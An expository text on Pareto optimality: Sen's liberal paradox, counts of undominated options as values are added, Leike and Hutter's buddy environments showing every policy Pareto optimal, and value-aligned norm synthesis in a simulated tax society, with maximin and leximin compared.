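Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even the weak principle can conflict with a very modest amount of personal freedom. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel, and two people, called Prude and Lewd.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
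| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would most like no one to read the book, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, but would rather read it than have no one read it.

Suppose each of them has the final say over their own reading. Prude then decides between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, so the collective ranking must put "nobody" above "Prude". Lewd decides between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, so "Lewd" goes above "nobody". But both of them would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so the weak Pareto principle puts "Prude" above "Lewd". The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society chooses, another ranks above it.

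Prude and Lewd both strictly prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it. But if each exercises their right, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it. That outcome isn't even weakly Pareto optimal, so the paradox doesn't depend on the strong Pareto principle.

The result doesn't require a single book that both people care about. Geist (2009), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a lecture on Sen's paper, sets out the proof, including the case where the two people's rights concern entirely different options. The first person ranks four options w, x, y, z and has the final say between x and y. The second ranks them y, z, w, x and has the final say between z and w. Their rights put x above y and z above w. Both people prefer y to z and w to x, so the principle adds those two rankings, which puts x above y, y above z, z above w, and w above x again. Mapping Ignorance, a science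 website, describes a more recent result by the philosopher Hun Chung, who found that the conflict can persist even if people understand the same events differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the weak principle with welfarism, the view that only people's levels of well-being determine how good a state of affairs is. Rights then matter only to the extent that people's preferences reflect them. A designer could add a column for personal freedom to a table of values and give "Lewd reads it" a higher score in that column than "Prude reads it". "Prude reads it" would then no longer score higher in every column, so the principle wouldn't apply to that pair.

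The main reply to Sen is that people can waive their rights, an idea Geist attributes to the philosopher Allan Gibbard's 1974 work. If both people insist on their rights, Lewd reads the book, which is Prude's last choice. Prude does better by agreeing to read it if Lewd agrees not to, and Lewd is happy to accept. Both prefer this outcome, and neither has lost a right against their will.

It is hard to get Prude to keep the bargain, because once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would most like to leave it unread. Somebody would have to check that Prude was reading it, and anyone who thinks reading is a private matter has reason to object to that.

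## How many options pass each test

The usefulness of either test depends on how many options it rules out. Of the workshop's four original sets of rules, the strong test excluded two and the weak test one. When options are compared on more values, both tests exclude far fewer of them.

### Counting the survivors

Suppose n options have random scores on d values, and the scores on each value are independent of the scores on the others. The scores come from a continuous scale, so ties essentially never happen. Without ties, the same options pass both tests. Let M_d(n) be the expected number of options that pass. With one value, only the highest scorer passes, so M₁(n) = 1.

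To add another value, line up the options from best to worst on it. Only the u − 1 options ahead of the one in place u could dominate it, and one of them does if it is also better on all the other values. The option in place u therefore passes if and only if it passes among the first u options on the other d − 1 values. Because the values are independent, an option's place in the line carries no information about its other scores. Its chance of passing is therefore M_{d−1}(u)/u, and adding up these chances gives

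M_d(n) = M_{d−1}(1)/1 + M_{d−1}(2)/2 + … + M_{d−1}(n)/n

*A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) gives the same recursion for the probability that a single option passes. For 100 options and two values, the average number that pass is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. For three values, it is 1/1 + 1.5/2 + 1.83/3 + … over 100 terms, or about 14.3, where each numerator is the two-value average for a menu with as many options as the denominator.

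| Number of values | Expected number of 100 options that pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 43.9 |
| 7 | 72.5 |
| 10 | 93.8 |

With ten values, an option with random scores has a 94% chance of passing, so passing is almost no evidence that an option is good. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on some further rule, such as picking the option whose lowest score is highest. O'Neill studied the same count for players bargaining over a list of outcomes in *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games* (1981).

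If the number of values stays fixed, a smaller share of options passes as the menu gets longer. With two values, only about 14 of a million options pass. But a few extra values can undo this. Jacobovic and Zuk show that as the menu gets longer, a given option's chance of passing approaches 1 if the number of values grows faster than the natural logarithm of the number of options, and approaches 0 if it grows more slowly. That logarithm is 4.6 for 100 options and only 13.8 for a million.

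When there are enough values, the tests are unlikely to exclude any option. One option beats another on all d values with probability 1/2^d, and there are n(n − 1) ways to choose the winner and the loser from n options. Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues (2026) note in *From Gaussian to stable and back* that the expected number of such pairs is n(n − 1)/2^d. For 100 options and 20 values, this is 9,900/1,048,576, so there is less than a 1% chance that any option fails. Ilienko and Jin (2026) prove in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that failing options disappear once the number of values passes about 2.885 times the natural logarithm of n. That is about 13 values for 100 options and 40 for a million.

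Designed systems are not random draws. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment a little closer to design. Each option combined ten yes-or-no choices, and each choice contributed a random amount to each objective. Options that share most of their choices therefore get similar scores, which the calculation above does not allow for. The pattern was still much the same, with under 5% of the options Pareto optimal for two objectives, about half for seven, and more than 99% for twenty.

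If a designer can adjust the options continuously, infinitely many usually pass, so it is more useful to ask how many examples are needed to represent them. *Few for Many* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts the number at around k^(d−1), where d is the number of values and k is the number of examples needed along each dimension of the Pareto front (the score vectors of all the Pareto-optimal options). With k = 10, two values need 10 examples, four need 1,000 and ten need a billion.

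### When values rise and fall together

The figure of 1/2^d comes from multiplying d chances of one half, which is correct only if the values are independent. If the options had the same order from best to worst on safety and access, only one would pass. If the two orders were opposite, every option would pass, as in a zero-sum game.

One pair of opposed values can make every option Pareto optimal, whatever the other values are. Suppose a workshop compares sets of rules on several values, including opening hours and hours of quiet for the neighbours. The workshop is noisy whenever it is open, so each extra opening hour removes an hour of quiet. If no two sets of rules have the same opening hours, all of them are Pareto optimal, including any that are terrible for safety.

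Cristi, Kong and Zhang (2026), in *The Pareto Secretary Problem*, work out what happens between these extremes. Their subject is how to choose among candidates who arrive one at a time, when any candidate whom no other dominates counts as a success. For two values whose scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the expected number of survivors on a long menu is the number under independence multiplied by

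1 − ρ × arccos(ρ) / √(1 − ρ²)

The multiplier is about 0.4 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 2.2 at −0.5. So moderate correlation changes the number of survivors a lot, but it still grows with the logarithm of n.

Other kinds of dependence can have a much larger effect. Cristi and colleagues also construct scores that come in tiers. Every option in a higher tier beats every option in a lower one on all values, and scores within a tier are independent. They choose the tier sizes so that the highest occupied tier usually contains a single option. With 100 options, the chance that it contains more than one is at most 4/101. So at least 96% of the time, one option beats the other 99 on every value, whether there are two values or twenty.

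Real tables probably lie between these cases. Badly drafted rules may do poorly on every value, which makes scores rise and fall together, while limited money and space force trade-offs, so that a higher score on one value tends to come with a lower score on another. The number of columns is therefore a poor guide by itself to how many options pass. Far fewer will pass with ten columns that measure roughly the same thing than with ten unrelated ones.

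### Coarse ratings

Ties affect the counts for the two tests differently. On a five-point scale, a 5 on any one value is enough to pass the weak test, because no alternative can score higher on that value. If each mark from 1 to 5 is equally likely and the marks are independent, an option gets at least one 5 across d values with probability 1 − 0.8^d, which is 49% with three values and 89% with ten.

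Those percentages do not depend on the number of options. With three values and continuous scores, the share of options that pass shrinks as the number of options grows, but with five-point ratings, at least 49% are expected to pass the weak test even if there are a million options.

The strong test is much more selective on a long menu. With three values, one option in 125 gets full marks, so a menu of 1,000 options will almost certainly include at least one such option, and on average about eight. An option with full marks dominates every option without them, so only those eight or so are Pareto optimal. The weak test keeps every option that scores 5 on at least one value, which is about 488 options.

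Pass-or-fail marks are coarser still. Jacobovic and Zuk show that if each mark is a pass with probability p, an option's chance of being Pareto optimal approaches p^d, its chance of passing on all d values, as the number of options grows. With ten values and even odds of passing, that is about one in a thousand. But 99.9% of options pass on at least one value, and all of those are weakly Pareto optimal.

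Rounding continuous scores to whole marks can add options to the weakly optimal set but never remove any, because if y beats x on every value after rounding, it also did before. Under the strong test, rounding can remove options. For example, neither (4.4, 2) nor (4.3, 3) dominates the other, but they round to (4, 2) and (4, 3), so the second now dominates the first.

### What adding a value can change

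Adding a value never removes an option from the weakly optimal set. Suppose x is weakly Pareto optimal on the first d values, and a designer adds another. Any option that beat x on all d + 1 values would also beat it on the first d, and no option does that, so x is still weakly optimal.

Adding a value can remove an option from the Pareto optimal set, but only if another option ties with it on every old value and is better on the new one. Suppose x is Pareto optimal on the first d values and y dominates it once there are d + 1. Then y is at least as good as x on each of the first d values. It can't be strictly better on any of them, or it would already have dominated x, so it must be better on the new value.

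The owner's three sets of rules show both effects. Their scores for safety, access and quiet were E (7, 1, 2), F (7, 9, 8) and G (6, 9, 9). This is what passes as the owner adds one column at a time:

| Values considered | Weakly Pareto optimal | Strongly Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | E, F | E, F |
| Safety, access | E, F, G | F |
| Safety, access, quiet | E, F, G | F, G |

E and F tie on safety, so adding access can break the tie and remove E from the strong column, though E stays in the weak one. G ties with F on access, so it joins the weak column when access is added. It passes the strong test only after quiet is added, because it leads on that value.

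This matters when somebody objects that a designer has forgotten a value. Under the weak test, adding the value can make more systems pass, but it can never make a passing system fail, however badly that system scores on it. Adding a value on which every option ties makes every option weakly Pareto optimal but doesn't change which options pass the strong test.

Anyone who can add columns can also manipulate both tests. The workshop's old option D would score highest in a column for "similarity to the current rules", so adding that column would let D pass both tests even though it is worse than B for both Ana and Ben.

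### A menu on which every policy passes

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that with enough columns even the strong test excludes no options. Their columns are environments, and their options are policies. At each step, an agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy specifies an action for every possible history. Its score in an environment is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted so that the total stays finite.

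The theorem concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of universal intelligence. AIXI gives every computable environment a positive weight and chooses actions to maximise its weighted average reward. In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal across these environments. A policy that dominated AIXI would have a higher weighted average reward, which is impossible because AIXI's is already the maximum.

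Every policy passes the weak test here. The class includes a "hell" environment that always gives reward 0 and a "heaven" environment that always gives reward 1, whatever the agent does. All policies tie in both, so none can do better than another in every environment. A policy can fail the strong test despite these ties, so Leike and Hutter construct "buddy environments" to show that every policy passes it too.

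Take any policy π, however foolish, and suppose that a rival policy dominates it.

1. The rival must earn more than π in some environment, so the two policies must differ. There is a history that both could produce and after which they choose different actions, at a point where future rewards still count.
2. Build an environment that first replays the observations and rewards from that history. Both policies act identically up to this point and collect the same rewards.
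3. At the next step, the environment pays 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever if it takes any other.
4. In this environment π earns more than the rival, so the rival does not dominate π after all.

Suppose π always presses the left button, and the rival presses left twice and then right. The buddy environment gives both the same rewards for the first two steps. From the third step on, it gives a reward of 1 at every step if the third press was left, and 0 if it was right. If the rewards at successive steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, π's weighted total is higher by 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4.

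The buddy environment is always computable, even if π isn't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action, so it belongs to the class of environments that AIXI considers. For every rival policy, there is such an environment in which the rival does worse than π, so no policy dominates any other. Hutter's 2002 theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is still true, but it doesn't set AIXI apart, since a policy that always does nothing is also Pareto optimal, and so is one that tries to earn as little reward as possible.

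Dominance cannot give contrived environments less weight than realistic ones. Anyone who objects that performance in buddy environments should not matter, because they are designed to favor one policy, would have to exclude them from the class altogether. Leike and Hutter point out that restricting the class to environments with finitely many states would not exclude them, because buddy environments already have finitely many states.

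Weights could make contrived environments count for less, and AIXI has the highest possible weighted average under its own weights. Those weights favour environments with short programs, but which programs are short depends on the universal Turing machine, in effect the programming language, used to write them. Leike and Hutter apply the buddy construction to AIXI, using an environment that gives reward 0 forever after AIXI's first action and 1 forever after any other first action. A different choice of machine can give this environment nearly all the weight, and AIXI's average under the new weights is then close to 0, while the best available is close to 1. They conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of machine, and nobody has found a natural one.

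## Choosing norms for several values: the compatibility-maximising system

The result about AIXI depends on an unlimited number of environments. With only a few values, both tests can exclude many alternatives. Montes and Sierra use two values, equality and fairness, to choose tax rules for a simulated society. They also propose a rule for picking a single winner and compare it with Pareto optimality.

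Norms regulate the agents from outside, because a designer who hosts a platform often can't see or change how its agents make decisions. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* describes norms as constraints that define acceptable conduct, and values as goals to pursue within those constraints. It warns that badly chosen constraints may rule out the conduct that serves the values best. Montes and Sierra search over the constraints themselves.

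### Norms with adjustable numbers

A norm in the model is a regulation with parameters, such as an income tax with a rate for each bracket. A normative system is a set of norms with every parameter fixed. The feasible set is the family of systems that have the same norms but different parameter values.

The society has 200 agents, each of whom starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. Ten of them are evaders, who always try to avoid paying tax. At every step the agents fall into five groups of 40, from poorest to richest, and four norms apply:

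- **Tax:** each wealth group pays its own rate, between 0 and 100% of current wealth.
- **Redistribution:** each group receives a set share of the common fund, which its members split equally. The five shares add up to 100%.
- **Detection:** the authorities catch each evader with a set probability, at most 50%.
- **Fine:** an evader who is caught pays the tax plus an extra amount, up to everything the evader owns.

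The designer therefore chooses 12 numbers. At each step, the fund grows by 5% before the money goes back to the agents, including evaders. Evaders always evade and the others always pay, so the result depends only on the norms and chance.

### From end states to alignment scores

The designer's scoring function f_v grades each state of the society on value v, from −1 to 1. The alignment score of a normative system N with v is the expected grade of the final state:

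Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(final state under N)]

Montes and Sierra estimate this by simulating the society 500 times for 10 steps each and averaging the results. They score only the final state, so a system that ruined half the population at step 5 and restored it by step 10 would not score any lower for it. They mention that a designer could score every state instead.

The equality score is 1 − 2 × Gini index. Fairness means that evaders should end up poor, and its score is

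2 × (share of evaders in the poorest fifth) − 1

If seven of the ten evaders are in the poorest fifth, the score is 0.4. The score captures a narrow idea of fairness because it ignores what happens to everyone who pays.

A combined score multiplies the scores on the two values. When both are negative, the product gets a minus sign so that two failures don't count as a success. For example, −0.5 on each value gives −0.25.

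These formulas don't force equality and fairness to conflict. If 190 agents had 50 each and the ten evaders had 49, equality would be about 0.998 and fairness would be 1. Any trade-off must come from the limits of the four norms, or from the search failing to find the best numbers.

### What the search found

Montes and Sierra can learn a system's score only by simulating it, so they search with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of 100 normative systems by selection and breeding. To choose each parent, the algorithm picks two systems at random and takes the one with the higher score. It blends the numbers of two parents to produce new systems. The five best systems from each generation replace the five worst new ones. The search ends when a system scores above 0.9, when 50 generations pass without an improvement, or after 500 generations.

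They ran one search for each target. The table lists tax rates and shares of the fund in order from the poorest group to the richest.

| Optimised for | Tax rates (%) | Shares of the fund (%) | Chance of detection | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% |
| Combined score | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% |

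Under the equality system, all groups pay fairly similar rates and most get similar shares back. Rich agents pay more in absolute terms, so the wealth gaps shrink. In a sample run, most of the evaders became the richest agents.

The fairness system takes most of its money from the two richest groups, where uncaught evaders accumulate, and gives the largest share to the middle. The poorest group pays and receives almost nothing, so evaders who fall into it stay there. Many law-abiding agents also end up poor.

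Montes and Sierra measure how much each norm contributes to the score using the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its members. They switch the norms on one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each norm with the average change it makes to the score. A norm that is switched off takes its baseline value. In the baseline there is no tax, no detection and no fines, and everyone gets an equal share of an empty fund, so nobody's wealth changes. The equality system scores 0.61 more than the baseline, and the tax rates account for 0.50 of that. In the fairness system, redistribution, detection and the fine contribute between 0.42 and 0.46 each, and the tax rates contribute 0.19.

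These are the alignment scores of each system, including the one that maximises compatibility:

| Optimised for | Equality | Fairness | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Combined score | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The baseline scores are about what chance would produce. Wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of about 1/3, which gives an equality score of 0.33. About a fifth of the evaders start in the poorest fifth, which gives a score of 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6.

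Each of the four optimised systems beats the baseline on both values, so the baseline fails both the weak test and the strong one. The equality system ranks best on equality, followed by the compatibility, combined and fairness systems, and the order is reversed on fairness. Switching from one of the four to another therefore gains on one value and loses on the other, so none dominates another.

However, optimising for fairness also raises equality from 0.34 to 0.60, whereas optimising for equality leaves fairness below zero.

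### The most compatible system

Values are compatible to degree d under a normative system if the system's alignment score with each value is at least d. Under the fairness system, equality and fairness are compatible to degree 0.60 and to any lower degree. The highest degree to which a set of values is compatible is the lowest of their alignment scores.

Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, introduced this measure and left the search for the highest possible degree to future work. The 2022 paper carries it out. The compatibility-maximising normative system is

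N‡ = argmax_N min_v Algn(N, v)

The compatibility-maximising system is the one whose lowest alignment score across the values is highest, so choosing it applies the maximin rule to values.

The search returned a system with tax rates of 4, 60, 74, 33 and 58% and a fine of 85%, the highest of all. In a sample run, the agents split into two narrow clusters, one below a wealth of 50 and one above it, and all the evaders were in the poorer cluster. Both alignment scores were 0.74, although the target did not require them to be equal.

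The combined-score system fines evaders less and catches them less often than the system with the harshest fine, yet it scores higher on fairness (0.88 against 0.74). Montes and Sierra take this as further evidence that the norms aimed only at evaders are not the main reason evaders stay poor.

The compatibility-maximising system is not clearly the better compromise. Compared with the combined-score system, it gains 0.03 on equality and loses 0.14 on fairness, and Montes and Sierra concede that it may not be much of an improvement. A designer who prefers it has to care a lot about the lowest score and accept that 0.74 on equality is as good as 0.74 on fairness. The two scores share a range from −1 to 1, but that does not establish that equal scores are equally good.

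### Their comparison with Pareto optimality

Montes and Sierra describe compatibility maximisation and Pareto optimality as "analogous, although not identical, concepts". They explain that an outcome is not Pareto optimal if an alternative makes one participant better off and leaves the others as they were, whereas a system of norms is not compatibility-maximising if an alternative is better aligned with all the values.

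The compatibility-maximising system passes the weaker test, that no alternative is better on every value, because any system that beat it on both values would also have a higher lowest score.

But three of the other four systems in the table also pass the weak test, so passing it is not enough to make a system the compatibility-maximising one. The equality system passes, despite a lowest score of −0.28, because no other system in the table scores more than 0.95 on equality. The fairness and combined-score systems also pass.

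A system can also fail to be compatibility-maximising even when no alternative is better on every value. The combined-score system, at (0.71, 0.88), is not compatibility-maximising because the system at (0.74, 0.74) has a higher lowest score, though it is worse on fairness. Every compatibility-maximising system satisfies Montes and Sierra's condition, but other systems can satisfy it too, so it can't serve as a definition.

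The difference between Pareto optimality and the weaker test doesn't affect their results. No two systems in the table tie on either value, so the same four systems pass both tests and the same baseline fails both. The difference would matter if the family also contained a system at, say, (0.74, 0.80). That system would dominate the one they found, because it would tie on one value and be better on the other, but the two would be equally compatible.

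All these verdicts are relative to the systems the search found. The equality and fairness searches could stop once a candidate passed 0.9, and both results did, so the systems labelled optimal may not be the best in the family. If a better system exists, the compatibility-maximising one may not pass either test.

### The lowest average and the average lowest score

Montes and Sierra point out that maximising compatibility is different from scoring each final state by its lowest value and then maximising the average, because in general an expectation and a minimum can't be swapped.

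Suppose that system J ends half its runs with perfect equality and neutral fairness, and the other half the other way round, while system K always ends in the same middling state:

| System | Half the runs | Other half | Alignment scores | Lowest alignment score | Average of each run's lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| K | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

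The compatibility rule selects J, even though every society governed by J ends with one of its values at 0. Averaging the lowest scores selects K instead.

The average lowest score is never higher than the lowest average score. In every run, the lowest score is no higher than the equality score, so its average is no higher than the average equality score, and the same is true for fairness. The two figures are equal if the same value is lowest in every run, and otherwise the average lowest score is lower.

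The choice between them also affects the Pareto tests. J beats K on both average alignment scores, so K isn't even weakly Pareto optimal on those averages. A designer who maximises the average lowest score can therefore choose a system that fails the weak test. This may be reasonable if the norms will govern only one society and nobody in it will benefit from how well things would have gone in another run. J is easier to defend for a designer who sets the norms of many separate societies and cares about the overall results.

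The gap probably exists in the tax society too. With ten evaders, a run's fairness score can only be a multiple of 0.2, so no run can score 0.74. If equality were 0.74 in every run, and fairness were 0.8 in 70% of runs and 0.6 in the rest, both would average 0.74, but the lower of the two scores in each run would average about 0.70.

However, there is no sign of anything as extreme as J. The combined score multiplies equality and fairness within each run, so its average would be very low if runs that were good for one value were bad for the other. Under the compatibility-maximising system, the average is 0.56, close to 0.74 × 0.74.

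### Pareto optimal alignment

*Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020), an earlier paper from the same institute in Barcelona, uses the strong test. The norms are fixed, and the agents, each with its own value, choose strategies. A combination of strategies leads to a "Pareto optimal alignment" if no other combination's alignment scores dominate its own. The columns of the table are therefore agents again, but the numbers measure how well the result serves each agent's value.

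Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that two agents, here called Alpha and Beta, play ten times. In each round, each agent gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 9 and the other gets 0.

An agent that values personal gain scores a round at −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1, depending on whether it received 0, 3, 6 or 9. An agent that values equality compares the two agents' accumulated wealth and scores the round at

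1 − 2 × (difference in wealth) / (total wealth)

The alignment score is the average over all rounds, estimated from 10,000 simulated games. Here every round counts, unlike in the tax society.

The paper also defines an alignment equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium with alignment scores as the payoffs. In one set of simulations, each agent cooperates at random with a fixed probability. If at least one of the agents values gain, the only equilibrium is for both always to defect. If both value equality, any pair of equal probabilities is an equilibrium, and always defecting is one such pair. Whether mutual defection passes the Pareto tests depends on what the agents value:

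| Alpha values | Beta values | Both always cooperate | Both always defect | Does always defecting pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Gain | (0.33, 0.33) | (−0.33, −0.33) | Neither test |
| Gain | Equality | (0.33, 1) | (−0.33, 1) | Only the weak test |
| Equality | Equality | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Both tests |

When Alpha values gain and Beta values equality, the strong and weak tests give different results for mutual defection. Switching to cooperation would raise Alpha's score by two thirds of a point and leave Beta's at 1. The paper correctly concludes that mutual defection is not Pareto optimal under its definition. Mutual defection would pass the weak test, because Beta's score is already as high as it can be.

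In other simulations, Alpha follows a rule, such as copying Beta's last move, after a random opening move. When Alpha values gain and Beta values equality, the agents again settle into defection, but this outcome now fails the weak test too. Alpha sometimes cooperates in the opening round while Beta defects. The resulting gap in wealth keeps Beta's equality score below its maximum, so both agents would do better with more cooperation.

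If Alpha values equality and Beta values gain, the agents settle into cooperation. The paper calls this Pareto optimal because equality, Alpha's value, is at its maximum. That shows only that no alternative is better on both values. Pareto optimality also requires that no alternative gives Beta more while keeping Alpha at the maximum. The conclusion still holds, because the paper's results for equality show that only steady cooperation reaches this maximum.

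### Searching for the whole Pareto front

A maximin search returns one system, whereas Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, look for the whole Pareto front and leave the choice until afterwards. They adapt the same tax society, treating each value as an objective and the norms' parameters as the variables. They test for Pareto optimality rather than the weaker condition, although they call ordinary dominance "strict".

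They run the society with two values and then with five. The government values equality, and the middle wealth group values fairness. The richest group wants as large a share of all wealth as possible, the second-richest wants to gain as much as possible from the common fund, and the poorest wants a low tax rate for itself. The second-poorest group has no value of its own.

Riad and colleagues ran four evolutionary algorithms 30 times each and compared them by hypervolume, which is how much of the space of possible scores, measured from a poor reference point, the solutions dominate. With two values, NSGA-II averaged 0.90 and MOMBI2 averaged 0.03. With five, MOEA/DD had the highest average at 0.39, while MOMBI2 averaged 0.38 and NSGA-II 0.32. The other algorithms found solutions that dominated most of MOMBI2's solutions to the two-value problem. An algorithm's front contains the solutions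 that nothing else in its own search dominates, so solutions from another search may still dominate most of them.

With two values, the system with the most equality scored 0.999996 on equality and 4.43 on fairness, and the fairest system scored 0.999925 on equality and 7 on fairness. Both are Pareto optimal among the solutions found, but the first would not be without its lead of 0.00007 on equality, because the second is far ahead on fairness. A designer who ignored differences that small would discard the first system.

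The five-value front is more varied. These are the systems that scored highest on each value:

| Best for | Equality | Fairness | Richest group's share of wealth | Second-richest group's gain | Low tax on the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 1.00 | 6.53 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Fairness | 0.76 | 7.00 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Richest group's share | −0.60 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
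| Second-richest group's gain | −0.49 | 2.83 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Low tax on the poorest | −0.23 | 6.23 | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The system in the third row takes 98% of the poorest group's wealth in tax and leaves the richest fifth with 99.9% of all wealth. It is on the front because the richest group's share is one of the five values, and none of the other systems found does better on it.

The system therefore needs a way to choose one solution from the front. In a later workshop version, Riad and colleagues let the agents vote. Each agent puts most of its weight, for example 0.8, on one preferred norm parameter and splits the rest among the others. It then votes for the solution with the highest weighted sum of parameters, and the solution with the most votes wins. Every solution on the front is undominated, so the winner is too. But the agents compare the norms' parameters, such as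 a tax rate or a fine, rather than the solutions' scores on the values. An agent that cares about equality and puts most of its weight on the fine will vote for high fines even when another solution on the front has more equality.

Riad and colleagues' numbers aren't comparable with Montes and Sierra's, because they report fairness scores up to 7 where the original scale stops at 1, and the number of evaders varies at random. Even so, their two-value results show almost perfect equality alongside the highest fairness score they found. They explain that evaders are so few that making them poor barely affects the Gini index. This casts some doubt on whether 0.74 on both values is the best compromise in the original society. A longer search might find a better one, or the norms may rule one out. For example, the authorities can catch an evader at most half the time, and one who escapes keeps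 the tax and still gets a share of the fund.

### Learned values and evolved constitutions

In all of these experiments, the designers wrote the scoring functions, and everyone lived under one set of norms. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) change both in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They collect comparisons between pairs of behaviours, asking which better serves each value and which the agent prefers overall. Their method uses the answers about single values to learn one scoring function per value for the whole society. This assumes that people nearly agree on what equality or fairness means in a given setting, even if they disagree about how important it is.

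Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then group the agents by their answers about overall preference. Each group gets its own weights for the values and its own policy, trained to be approximately Pareto optimal and to suit those weights. They judge a grouping partly by how often each group's weights reproduce its members' choices, and partly by how much the groups disagree, since two groups with the same rankings could be merged.

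This avoids a compromise if each group can have its own policy, as users of a personal assistant can. It doesn't help with a tax code, which applies to everyone. A society with several groups would still need a rule for choosing one code, and the groups' weights would be an input to that choice.

Other recent work replaces numerical parameters with rules in ordinary language. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), the agents are language models, and a constitution is a set of written rules, each with a name, some guidance and a priority. If several rules apply, the agents follow the one with the highest priority. The feasible set is every constitution that somebody could write, and a program searches for one that keeps the society stable.

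*Internal vs. External* (2026) compares such evolved constitutions with ones that the agents write for themselves by proposing, debating and voting on amendments. The evolutionary search starts with no rules, and a language model adds, changes or removes rules to maximise a single score, S. Agents who vote on an amendment consider whether it would improve stability and cooperation and meet the group's needs.

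With a single score, any two constitutions are either ranked or tied, so neither Pareto test adds anything. Whoever wrote the formula for S has already settled the trade-offs between its components. A new constitution can score higher by raising one component of S while lowering another, and a designer who sees only the total won't know which component fell.

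## What maximising the lowest score guarantees

Montes and Sierra's compatibility-maximising system comes from maximin, the rule that picks the option whose lowest score is highest. The rule is best known from political philosophy, where John Rawls argued that people who didn't know which place in society they would get would choose the society whose worst place was best (Diaz 2024, *Pessimistic Evaluation*). That argument doesn't carry over to values, because values aren't places that people might end up in. Maximin appeals to designers because it doesn't let a very high score on one value make up for a very low score on another.

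### Maximin and the two tests

The argument that no system beats the compatibility-maximising one on every value works for any maximin option. If option x has a lowest score of m and option y beats it on every value, then all of y's scores are above m. That means x doesn't maximise the lowest score, so it isn't a maximin option. Every maximin option is therefore weakly Pareto optimal.

A Pareto optimal option does not always maximise the lowest score. In the workshop, option A scores 9 for Ana and 2 for Ben. It is Pareto optimal, but B (5, 8) and C (5, 5) both have a lowest score of 5, so A is not a maximin option.

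B and C both maximise the lowest score, although B dominates C. So an option that maximises the lowest score can fail the stronger test, Pareto optimality. The compatibility-maximising system would fail it if another system scored (0.74, 0.80).

On a finite menu, at least one maximin option is always Pareto optimal. If a maximin option x isn't Pareto optimal, some Pareto-optimal option y dominates it, because a chain of improvements on a finite menu always ends at an undominated option. Since y scores at least as high as x on every value, its lowest score is at least as high as x's, which is already the highest on the menu. So y is also a maximin option.

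Any option that dominates a maximin option is also a maximin option. If only one option has the highest lowest score, it must therefore be Pareto optimal. This applies to the compatibility-maximising system, at least among the systems in Montes and Sierra's results. If several options tie, the designer can discard any that another tied option dominates, without checking the options outside the tie.

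### Breaking ties with leximin

Leximin makes this extra step unnecessary. It compares two options by their lowest scores, then by their second-lowest if those tie, and so on. B and C tie at 5, but B's other score is 8 and C's is 5, so leximin picks B.

A leximin winner is always Pareto optimal. Suppose y dominates x, and list each option's scores from lowest to highest. Going from x to y raises some scores and lowers none, so it can't lower the number in any position on the sorted list. The total rises, so the lists differ somewhere, and y has the higher number in the first position where they differ. Leximin therefore ranks y above x, so x can't be a winner.

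If a ranking always places an option higher when one of its scores rises and the others stay the same, the ranking's top options are Pareto optimal (Moulin 2002, *Cardinal Welfarism*). Maximin doesn't have this property, because it ranks an option the same when Ben's score rises from 5 to 8 and Ana's stays at 5.

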